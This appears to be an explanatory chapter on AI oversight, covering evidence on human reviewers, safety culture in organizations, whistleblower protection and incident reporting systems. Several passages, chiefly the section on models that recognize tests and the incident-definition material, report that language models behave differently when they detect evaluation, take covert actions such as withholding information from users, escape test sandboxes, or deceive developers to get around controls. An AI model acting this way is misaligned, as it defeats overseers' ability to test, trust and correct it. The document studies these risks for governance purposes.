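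Experts may do better, though the evidence is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarizes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues report the strongest result in favor of explanations. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. They conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage remained after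 a statistical adjustment for this difference, but an analysis restricted to cases where every format was equally right or wrong found no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, physicians followed the model about 30% of the time in either format. The reasoning may have helped in other ways, but there is little evidence in these figures that it helped physicians catch errors.

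### Green's case against relying on human overseers

Many laws assume that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green thinks people are mostly unable to do what these policies require.

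Green argues that an agency typically buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. Green also cites evidence from practice. London police judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they are harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not remove it.

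Green also objects that a human overseer makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame. Detroit police once arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no purpose.

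Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, he would require it to explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm at all and why this particular one is reliable. If the plan includes a human overseer, the agency would need experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, showing that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. He would have everyone assume that the overseer will be ineffective until the agency produces this evidence. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already uses a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

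Human-centered designers can reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed jobs. Two years before Green's article, Shneiderman wrote that we should treat "human mistakes" as failures of design. An official who sees a score and two buttons has little to work with. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, agree that some organizations include a person only to satisfy a requirement. They think a human in the loop can work if the designers plan for it and can argue in detail that it does. The person must understand the system, have time to act, and have the means to intervene. When a language model changes code in a complex program, Manheim and Homewood think that watching it live is pointless, because often even the developers don't know what a change will do, and that tests or formal proofs have to be used instead.

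Green accepts that better designs may help. One that has done well in studies asks people to make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion. The experiments he demands would in effect validate the system together with its operator, and nothing in Shneiderman's approach rules that out. But if nobody has run the experiments, Green would keep the system out of use, whereas Shneiderman's recommendations for teams contain no such rule. Green's default seems right for high-stakes decisions, because people with AI advice scored well below the AI alone in both the car-price experiment and the trial by Goh and colleagues. A designer who believes that a better interface would close the gap can run a trial to test that. The requirement of public approval is harder to extend beyond government, for instance to a company that updates its product every week.

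Better design also does not answer all of Green's objections. He thinks police face recognition is unjust even when it is accurate. If an algorithm is unjust in this way, a more effective overseer only makes the algorithm harder to oppose.

### Models that recognize tests

All of this testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for the loan model, which receives a dozen numbers that don't show where they came from. It is less safe for a language model, because the text of a test often contains signs that it is a test, such as an oddly tidy problem or a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

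In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, versus 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included the idea that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions less common, so they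 could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear in real use.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that this made testing before release less reliable. Researchers have detected much of this behavior by reading the models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable record, so researchers will probably miss more cases in future.

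The strength of the evidence from a test depends on what the test measures. A high score on a hard task is good evidence that a model can do the task, provided the answers were not in its training data. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that the model cannot do it, since the model may have held back. Good behavior in a test is even weaker evidence of good behavior in use if the model could have recognized the test. Developers can make tests more predictive by building them from real tasks and comparing the results with records of actual use, but those records exist only after release, when the model may already have caused harm.

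## Safety culture inside an organization

Managers can release a system even after thorough testing gives a bad result. Whether they do depends on what they reward and what staff are willing to say. Safety researchers call such shared habits and priorities a safety culture, and Shneiderman's recommendations for organizations are meant to build one.

### Chernobyl and the parts of a safety culture

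An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor had exploded that April, when operators were running an experiment meant to make it safer during a power cut. James Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, quotes the Soviet engineer Grigori Medvedev on why nobody stopped them. A safety committee in Moscow had received the plan for the experiment in January and did nothing. Medvedev wrote that for 35 years people in the industry had not told each other about accidents, so nobody could learn from them.

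In 1992 the advisory group put more of the blame on the reactor's design, but it still found a poor safety culture, which it now saw among designers and regulators too. The group's definition of safety culture comes from the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under that definition, an organization has a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes give safety issues an overriding priority, so that these issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

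Reason, a British psychologist, divided the idea into five parts, which NHS Wales' *A guide to a just culture* restates for health workers:

- In an informed culture, people know the hazards of their work, and managers are open about them.
- In a reporting culture, staff report errors and near misses because they don't expect punishment and do expect someone to act.
- In a just culture, managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes.
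- In a flexible culture, the organization adapts to changing demands. In an emergency, for example, the decision may pass from the most senior person to the one who knows most.
- In a learning culture, people change how they work because of what reports and inspections reveal.

James Reason thinks an informed culture is, for most purposes, the same as a safety culture. Commercial aviation had about one fatal accident per million departures when he wrote, so an airline with no crashes could not tell whether it was safe or lucky. It had to learn from smaller failures, usually through confidential reporting systems, and staff would report those failures only if they trusted managers to treat them fairly.

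### Where a just culture draws the line

Reason uses three cases to show what fair treatment involves. He takes the first two from the safety consultant David Marx and adds the third himself. In each, a technician inspecting an aircraft at night misses a dangerous crack.

Three aircraft technicians each unintentionally miss a crack during an inspection, with the same result. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save effort. The third also uses a flashlight, but only because the stand is broken, no strong lights are available, and the aircraft is due to leave soon. Marx assigns blame according to whether the person knowingly took an unjustified risk. By that standard, only the second technician is to blame, and the airline is responsible for the third case. Punishment can't be based on the error or the damage,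 because both were the same in all three cases, or on rule-breaking alone, because the third technician also broke the rules.

Reason also recommends a "substitution test", in which managers imagine a colleague with similar training in the same position, knowing only what the person being judged knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, punishment serves no purpose.

An AI company's response to a safety failure can depend on its cause. Suppose an engineer starts a test of an agent that should have no internet access, and the agent gets online. If the engineer followed the checklist and missed a faulty setting, the company should fix the checklist. If the engineer skipped it to go home early, discipline may be fair. If the checking tool was down and a manager insisted on results that night, the company should look at the manager's deadline.

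Reason rejects a "no blame" policy because workers usually know who takes reckless risks and lose respect for managers who tolerate recklessness. But people disagree about where recklessness begins, so Reason wants colleagues as well as managers to take part in the judgment. Schuit (2021) surveyed and interviewed airline staff in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region for *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, and found that pilots and managers disagreed on this point. A pilot deciding whether to report a mistake therefore has to guess whether the manager will consider it reckless.

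### What leaders do and what staff see

Shneiderman wants leaders to state their commitment to safety, fund it and deal openly with failures. He recommends job notices that show this commitment to both current employees and applicants. He also suggests hiring specialists from fields such as health, organizational design and forensics.

The IAEA's advisory group expected every manager who read advice on safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it described visible signs that an outsider could check. The first two columns of the table below combine its advice with Shneiderman's, and the third gives examples of what an AI company could count.

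| What a manager does | What staff see | What the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Puts safety on the agenda of board meetings | Executives ask about hazards as well as launch dates | Decisions the board changed for safety reasons |
| Delays work when safety requires it | Managers defend the delay to people who wanted the product | Launches delayed or canceled, and for how long |
| Bases rewards on safety as well as output | A colleague who stopped a release gets promoted | Share of executives' bonuses that depends on safety |
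| Hires for safety | Job notices mention it, and specialists join the team | Safety posts filled, and how long people stay in them |
| Rehearses failures | Regular drills with time set aside for them | Time taken to detect and contain a simulated failure |

None of these numbers means much on its own. A company that never delays a launch may have excellent products or may ignore its testers. The number of delays is more informative when compared with the number of times testers asked for a delay.

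### Safety surveys and injuries

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking staff to rate statements about policies and practices, such as whether managers put safety before speed. The result is called the safety climate. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety, in settings from steel mills to hospitals, and found that higher climate scores went with fewer accidents or injuries. The correlation was −0.14 among individuals (27,639 people) and −0.39 among work groups and whole organizations (421 groups), where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

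Suppose both measures follow bell curves and we split the groups in half by climate score. With a correlation of −0.39, about 63% of the groups in the worse half would have more injuries than the median group, compared with 37% in the better half. With −0.14, the figures would be 54% and 46%. The correlation may be weaker for individuals partly because injuries are so rare that one person's record depends heavily on luck.

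Christian and colleagues also checked whether the link came from pessimistic people giving gloomy answers to every question, and it seems that it did not. Among groups, the correlation was stronger when the injury figures came from medical or regulatory records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own injuries (−0.21), although only two results used workers' own reports.

A correlation between safety climate and injuries doesn't show which affects the other. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by which one researchers measured first. A group's climate predicted its later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, but injuries predicted its later climate slightly better, at −0.29. People evidently think less of their employer's safety policies after someone gets hurt. Some surveys also include questions about how dangerous the job is, which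 depends mostly on the type of work. Roofers would get hurt more often than accountants under any management. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more of these irrelevant questions were more strongly linked to past injuries.

Stronger staff belief that management was committed to safety predicted fewer later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. This was the only part of the surveys whose effect was consistent across settings. Scores for safety procedures and safety communication had no clear relationship with later injuries. These results support Shneiderman's decision to put leadership first in his list for organizations, though the surveys measured how staff perceived managers' commitment, not what managers said.

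### Hospitals

Hospitals are a closer comparison with AI companies in one respect, because the people harmed are mostly patients, not staff. In *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that 76% of them linked better culture scores to fewer adverse events, meaning harm from care itself. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the effects, and some of the studies had mixed results. In one study of nine American hospitals, wards with better teamwork had fewer falls, but wards where staff reported more support from management had more falls. A 2013 meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant link.

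Larger studies have also had mixed results. One study of 52 hospitals found no link between overall climate and deaths or complications after surgery, although complications were less common where staff reported good communication with doctors. Another, of 62 emergency departments, found no link with preventable harm, but departments with better scores intercepted more errors before they reached the patient. A good safety culture should have this effect if errors were equally common across departments.

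Hospital studies have found opposite relationships between safety culture and patient outcomes. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a review, cites one study in which a positive safety culture was associated with 8% lower odds of death. Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two Norwegian hospital departments and found fewer adverse events in the one with the lower culture scores. Two departments provide limited evidence, but a hospital that compares its own wards by survey has little more.

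### The loss of Columbia

Accident investigations can reveal how a culture works in more detail than surveys can. During the space shuttle Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

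The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions for which there were pictures. Since those shuttles had returned safely, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. They also reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the images they needed to find out. NASA was working to complete a stage of the space station by a fixed date, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to it. The safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their funding and said little at key meetings.

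NASA's safety culture may have affected the Columbia crew's chance of survival. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early in the flight.

NASA's history shows that safety reforms can fall short. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. Seventeen years later, the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle program's safety work and that many of the old habits had returned. Accident reports are one-sided evidence, however, because investigators rarely study organizations that have the same habits but haven't had an accident, so we don't know how often such habits lead to disaster.

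### Can a program change the outcome?

To show that a safety program works, researchers have to introduce it in some places and not others. The psychologist Dov Zohar did this at an Israeli maintenance center for heavy equipment, in an experiment published in 2002. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Supervisors in the experimental groups got weekly feedback on how often they had discussed safety, which their managers also saw. Those supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose, while the control groups did not change in the same way.

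The experiment is good evidence that supervisors' behavior affects minor injuries in a workshop. It can't show that a similar program would prevent a disaster, because disasters are too rare in any workshop to measure the effect. Hospital evidence is weaker. A 2013 review by Renata Morello and colleagues found 21 studies of attempts to improve patient safety culture, only one of which was a randomized trial. The review found some support for regular ward visits by senior leaders, but limited evidence of definite effects.

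The case for safety culture in AI companies is modest. Better safety climates tend to precede fewer injuries, and at least one experiment suggests that managers can cause some of the improvement, but there is no comparable experiment in an AI company.

### Is the idea too vague to manage?

Critics who find the concept of safety culture too vague can cite its own advocates. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, acknowledges that there is no universal definition and lists several, including "the way we do things around here". Twelve years after Chernobyl, the IAEA (1998) admitted that nobody had adequately summarized the concept's practical applications. Beus and colleagues found surveys that divided safety climate into anything from one to twelve factors, and Vikan and colleagues cite a count of 127 survey tools in health care, none of which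 covered all the main dimensions. A concept this loose can also explain any accident afterward, because an investigator can always say that the culture was poor.

James Reason replies that culture includes what an organization has as well as what its members believe. Managers struggle to persuade adults to change their beliefs, but they can change reporting rules, equipment and schedules, and beliefs may follow. The IAEA's group takes a similar approach by listing questions for self-examination, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available.

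Specific practices are easier to measure than safety culture as a whole. A company can check whether it punishes people who report mistakes, and Zohar could count conversations about safety. An overall score is harder to interpret because two surveys may measure different things under the same name. A regulator would do better to ask an AI company about a few specific practices than to require "a strong safety culture".

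### Responsible-AI staff

The best-known study of these practices in AI companies, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations, conducted mostly in late 2019. All of them worked on fairness, accountability or similar concerns in AI products. Fourteen did this work alone. Eleven volunteered time outside their official jobs, and some did not know how to mention this in their performance reviews.

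Most of the workers said their employers acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. They often had to justify their work with product figures such as clicks and new users, which do not measure the harm they prevented. One data scientist had seen ethical concerns, but said that more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization".

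The sample was small, mostly American, and recruited partly through interviewees' own contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry. But the interviews show how a company can publish principles and still leave the work of applying them to whoever cares enough to do it. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, finds the same pattern in older research on business ethics. Large American companies in the 1990s readily adopted ethics codes, which cost little, but varied widely in whether they put them into practice.

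Participants at a workshop on the interview findings recommended that staff, oversight committees and board members be able to veto an AI system, and that nobody be able to overrule the veto for other reasons. The interviewed staff had nothing close to that power, and several had left their employers by the time the study appeared. Rakova (2021), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity*, connects these departures with events at Google, which had just fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid controversy over the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru.

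Frontier developers now employ far more safety researchers than these companies did, but their safety teams have not been stable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, formed to work on controlling systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its smaller mission alignment team and moved the members to other work.

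A company may have good reasons to spread safety staff across its product teams, where they can influence decisions earlier. OpenAI also advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at a salary of $555,000, which is the sort of job notice Shneiderman recommends. Outsiders would need figures on staffing, turnover and computing power to tell whether safety work was growing or shrinking relative to the rest of the company.

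### Employee warnings and whistleblower protection

A just culture protects people who report problems to their own managers. When the managers are the problem, employees need a way to report it outside the organization. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public in May 2024.

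The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the AI risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

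California has since put part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously through an internal channel, send them monthly updates on the company's response, and brief directors every quarter.

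The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and employees such as a sales engineer who sees a dangerous test result. It also limits catastrophic risk to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in May 2025 that would cover contractors and stop employers from making people sign away their protection. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

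Legal protection for whistleblowers may not be enough to make people speak up. A researcher who wins a retaliation case may still struggle to find another job in an industry with a handful of leading employers. Companies can make employees less afraid to speak up by publishing their whistleblowing policies, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that only OpenAI among seven developers had published its policy in full.

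### Does commitment survive competition?

Shneiderman acknowledges skeptics' worry that schedules, budgets and competition will make companies' commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Events since 2025 are good evidence for that worry. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's new models had days for safety checks, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without any safety documentation.

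Competition has influenced the written safety policies of two companies. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

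Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But in making it, Anthropic concedes the skeptics' main point. Companies can keep up some parts of a safety culture, such as training and drills, without losing much ground to rivals. Keeping a promise to stop would set them back the most, so it's the part that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to give up unless its rivals have to stop too.

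The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI developers on their safety practices. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. The other five companies in the December edition were in the D range. No company got better than a D in either edition for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. The grades are based largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer.

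### Annual safety reports

Shneiderman answers the skeptics by proposing that companies issue annual safety reports with standard measures, under independent oversight. A company that cut its safety work would then have to publish the decline. Anthropic already promises risk reports every three to six months under its new policy, and starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. But each company still chooses most of what it measures, so readers can't easily compare companies or track one company over time.

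Factories have had a standard measure for decades. American employers calculate

*injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked*

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A plant with 6 injuries in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3, and anyone can compare it with a larger plant. AI has no agreed equivalent for either half of the fraction. An incident could be one harmful answer or one fault that produced a million of them, and a company could divide by users, conversations or hours of agents' work. The choice could change a company's ranking completely.

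Even a standard measure such as the number of reported injuries can mislead. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus for a good safety record. An AI company that paid its executives more for a low incident count would create the same temptation to underreport. The annual reports would therefore need some figures that do not improve when staff stay silent, such as the time between the last safety test and the release, the number of testers' objections that managers overruled, and the turnover of safety staff. Someone outside the company would also have to check these figures.

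## Reporting failures and near misses

An annual safety report can include only the failures that somebody reported. Shneiderman therefore wants organizations to collect and share reports of failures and near misses. The best-known model is a system NASA runs for American aviation.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. United also told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Linda Connell,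 a former director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, recalls in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The agency could fine pilots or suspend their licences, so they had little reason to tell it about their mistakes. The pilots' union said another organization had to receive the reports and suggested NASA, which studies aviation but does not regulate it. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 with money from the FAA. Its analysts are mostly current or retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

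Anyone can file a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them, private and other general aviation pilots sent 16%, and flight attendants sent 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together sent less than 10%.

### From a report to an alert

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart, descends 500 feet too low, notices and climbs back. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to the report:

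1. The pilot fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event, and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. If the chart looks dangerous, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved. In the published version, the airport is often called "ZZZ".
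5. NASA destroys the original. Analysts select some reports for a public database, about 7% of the total when Connell retired in 2018.

The returned strip helps protect the pilot from punishment by proving the date of the report. If the FAA learns about the descent from another source, such as radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot reported it within ten days. The FAA also cannot use the report itself as evidence against the pilot.

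These protections do not cover someone who reports an accident or a crime. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached. James Reason draws a similar line for a just culture, but under these rules an honest mistake loses its protection if it ends in an accident.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. It sends urgent alerts as bulletins and less urgent ones as notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. After pilots reported being dazzled by mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA issued an alert. The state's energy commission heard about it, and the mirrors' resting position was eventually changed. In another case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

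Most of the aviation safety reports NASA receives do not lead to an alert. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. The other reports can still reveal patterns over the years. NASA says reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

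### What the number of reports can't tell us

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and now usually gets more than 10,000, with a total of over 2.3 million. Flying has obviously not become 25 times as dangerous. The number of reports, *R*, depends on both the number of events, *N*, and the share of them that people report, *q*:

*R = N × q*

Suppose 1,000 crews descend too low in a year and 20% of them report it to NASA, which gives 200 reports. The next year, after a safety campaign, 600 crews make the mistake and 40% report it. NASA then receives 240 reports, a 20% increase, even though the number of events fell by 40%.

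Nobody knows *q* for most kinds of event, and it varies because people have more reason to report a mistake that could lose them their licence than a faulty runway light. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules, so many people report without needing protection, but that doesn't tell us how many stay silent. The database can show that a hazard exists and has occurred at least a certain number of times, but not how common it is or whether it is getting worse.

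Researchers have a rough estimate of how many drug side effects go unreported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and drug companies. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them. American doctors mostly have no such duty, and a busy doctor may not be sure the drug was to blame. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of reporting in 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. Nobody has a comparable count of aviation's unreported events, so we can't conclude that pilots are more forthcoming than doctors.

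Voluntary reports also miss some kinds of harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many arthritis patients are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Similarly, people will notice an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers, but not a chatbot that makes thousands of medical decisions slightly worse. Only a study that compares people who use the chatbot with people who don't could detect that harm.

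### Near misses and fixed ratios

The United flight of October 1974 revealed the same danger as the TWA crash without killing anyone. Near misses are also more common than accidents, the people involved survive to describe them, and their reports can identify the safeguard that worked. For example, a pilot who noticed the mountain in time can say what drew their attention to it.

Some safety managers have treated near misses as predictors of accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird put the number of near misses at 600 for each serious injury. The idea has also reached AI policy. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of a research paper, gives an estimate of 300 near misses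 for each harmful event.

If such a ratio were fixed, a company that halved its near misses would also halve its disasters. There are good reasons to doubt it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records are no longer available to check. A simple calculation also shows why no single ratio could hold everywhere. Let *b* be the chance that the last safeguard fails once something has gone wrong. Then

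*near misses per accident = (1 − b) / b*

The number of near misses per accident depends on how often the last safeguard fails. If it fails one time in ten, there are nine near misses for each accident, and if it fails one time in a thousand, there are 999. Descending too early leads to more near misses per accident over flat farmland than near a mountain, because the pilot is much less likely to crash. Since the ratio rises as safeguards improve, a company with more near misses per accident may be better protected.

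Minor events may have different causes from disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP's efforts to prevent personal injuries such as falls and cuts had done little to prevent an explosion. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that the company had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its chemical processes were safe.

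A near miss is good evidence about one route to an accident but poor evidence about the overall accident rate. If one agent reaches the internet without permission, an AI developer learns a lot about whether an agent will escape from a test, but 300 rude answers from a chatbot are very little evidence of that risk.

### Where AI companies report now

The AI Incident Database is the public collection closest in spirit to NASA's, and its founder modeled it on aviation's practice of recording past failures. It contains more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit a published account, such as a news story, and editors group accounts of the same event. But failures that stay inside a company don't reach the database, and it concentrates on harm that has already occurred.

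Developers share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to tell each other about vulnerabilities, attacks on their models and dangerous new capabilities. It is not clear how the companies use the agreement.

Laws on AI incidents differ mainly in which events they cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It classifies events by their real-world effects and counts near misses as incidents.

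The October 2026 federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA instead defines incidents in terms of control. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition is stricter than most, since an agent that escapes from a test has caused a control incident even if it does nothing harmful. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

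| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm described in a published source | None | The database's editors | Everything in the entry |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
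| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A safety incident, under a law amended to be closer to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | A "serious incident" | Up to 15 days, less for the gravest | National authorities | No routine publication |
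| US federal guidance (voluntary) | A control incident or near-miss | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Companies should share information publicly |

California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, mostly requires companies to report only after actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* noted that New York's original bill was broader, requiring a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

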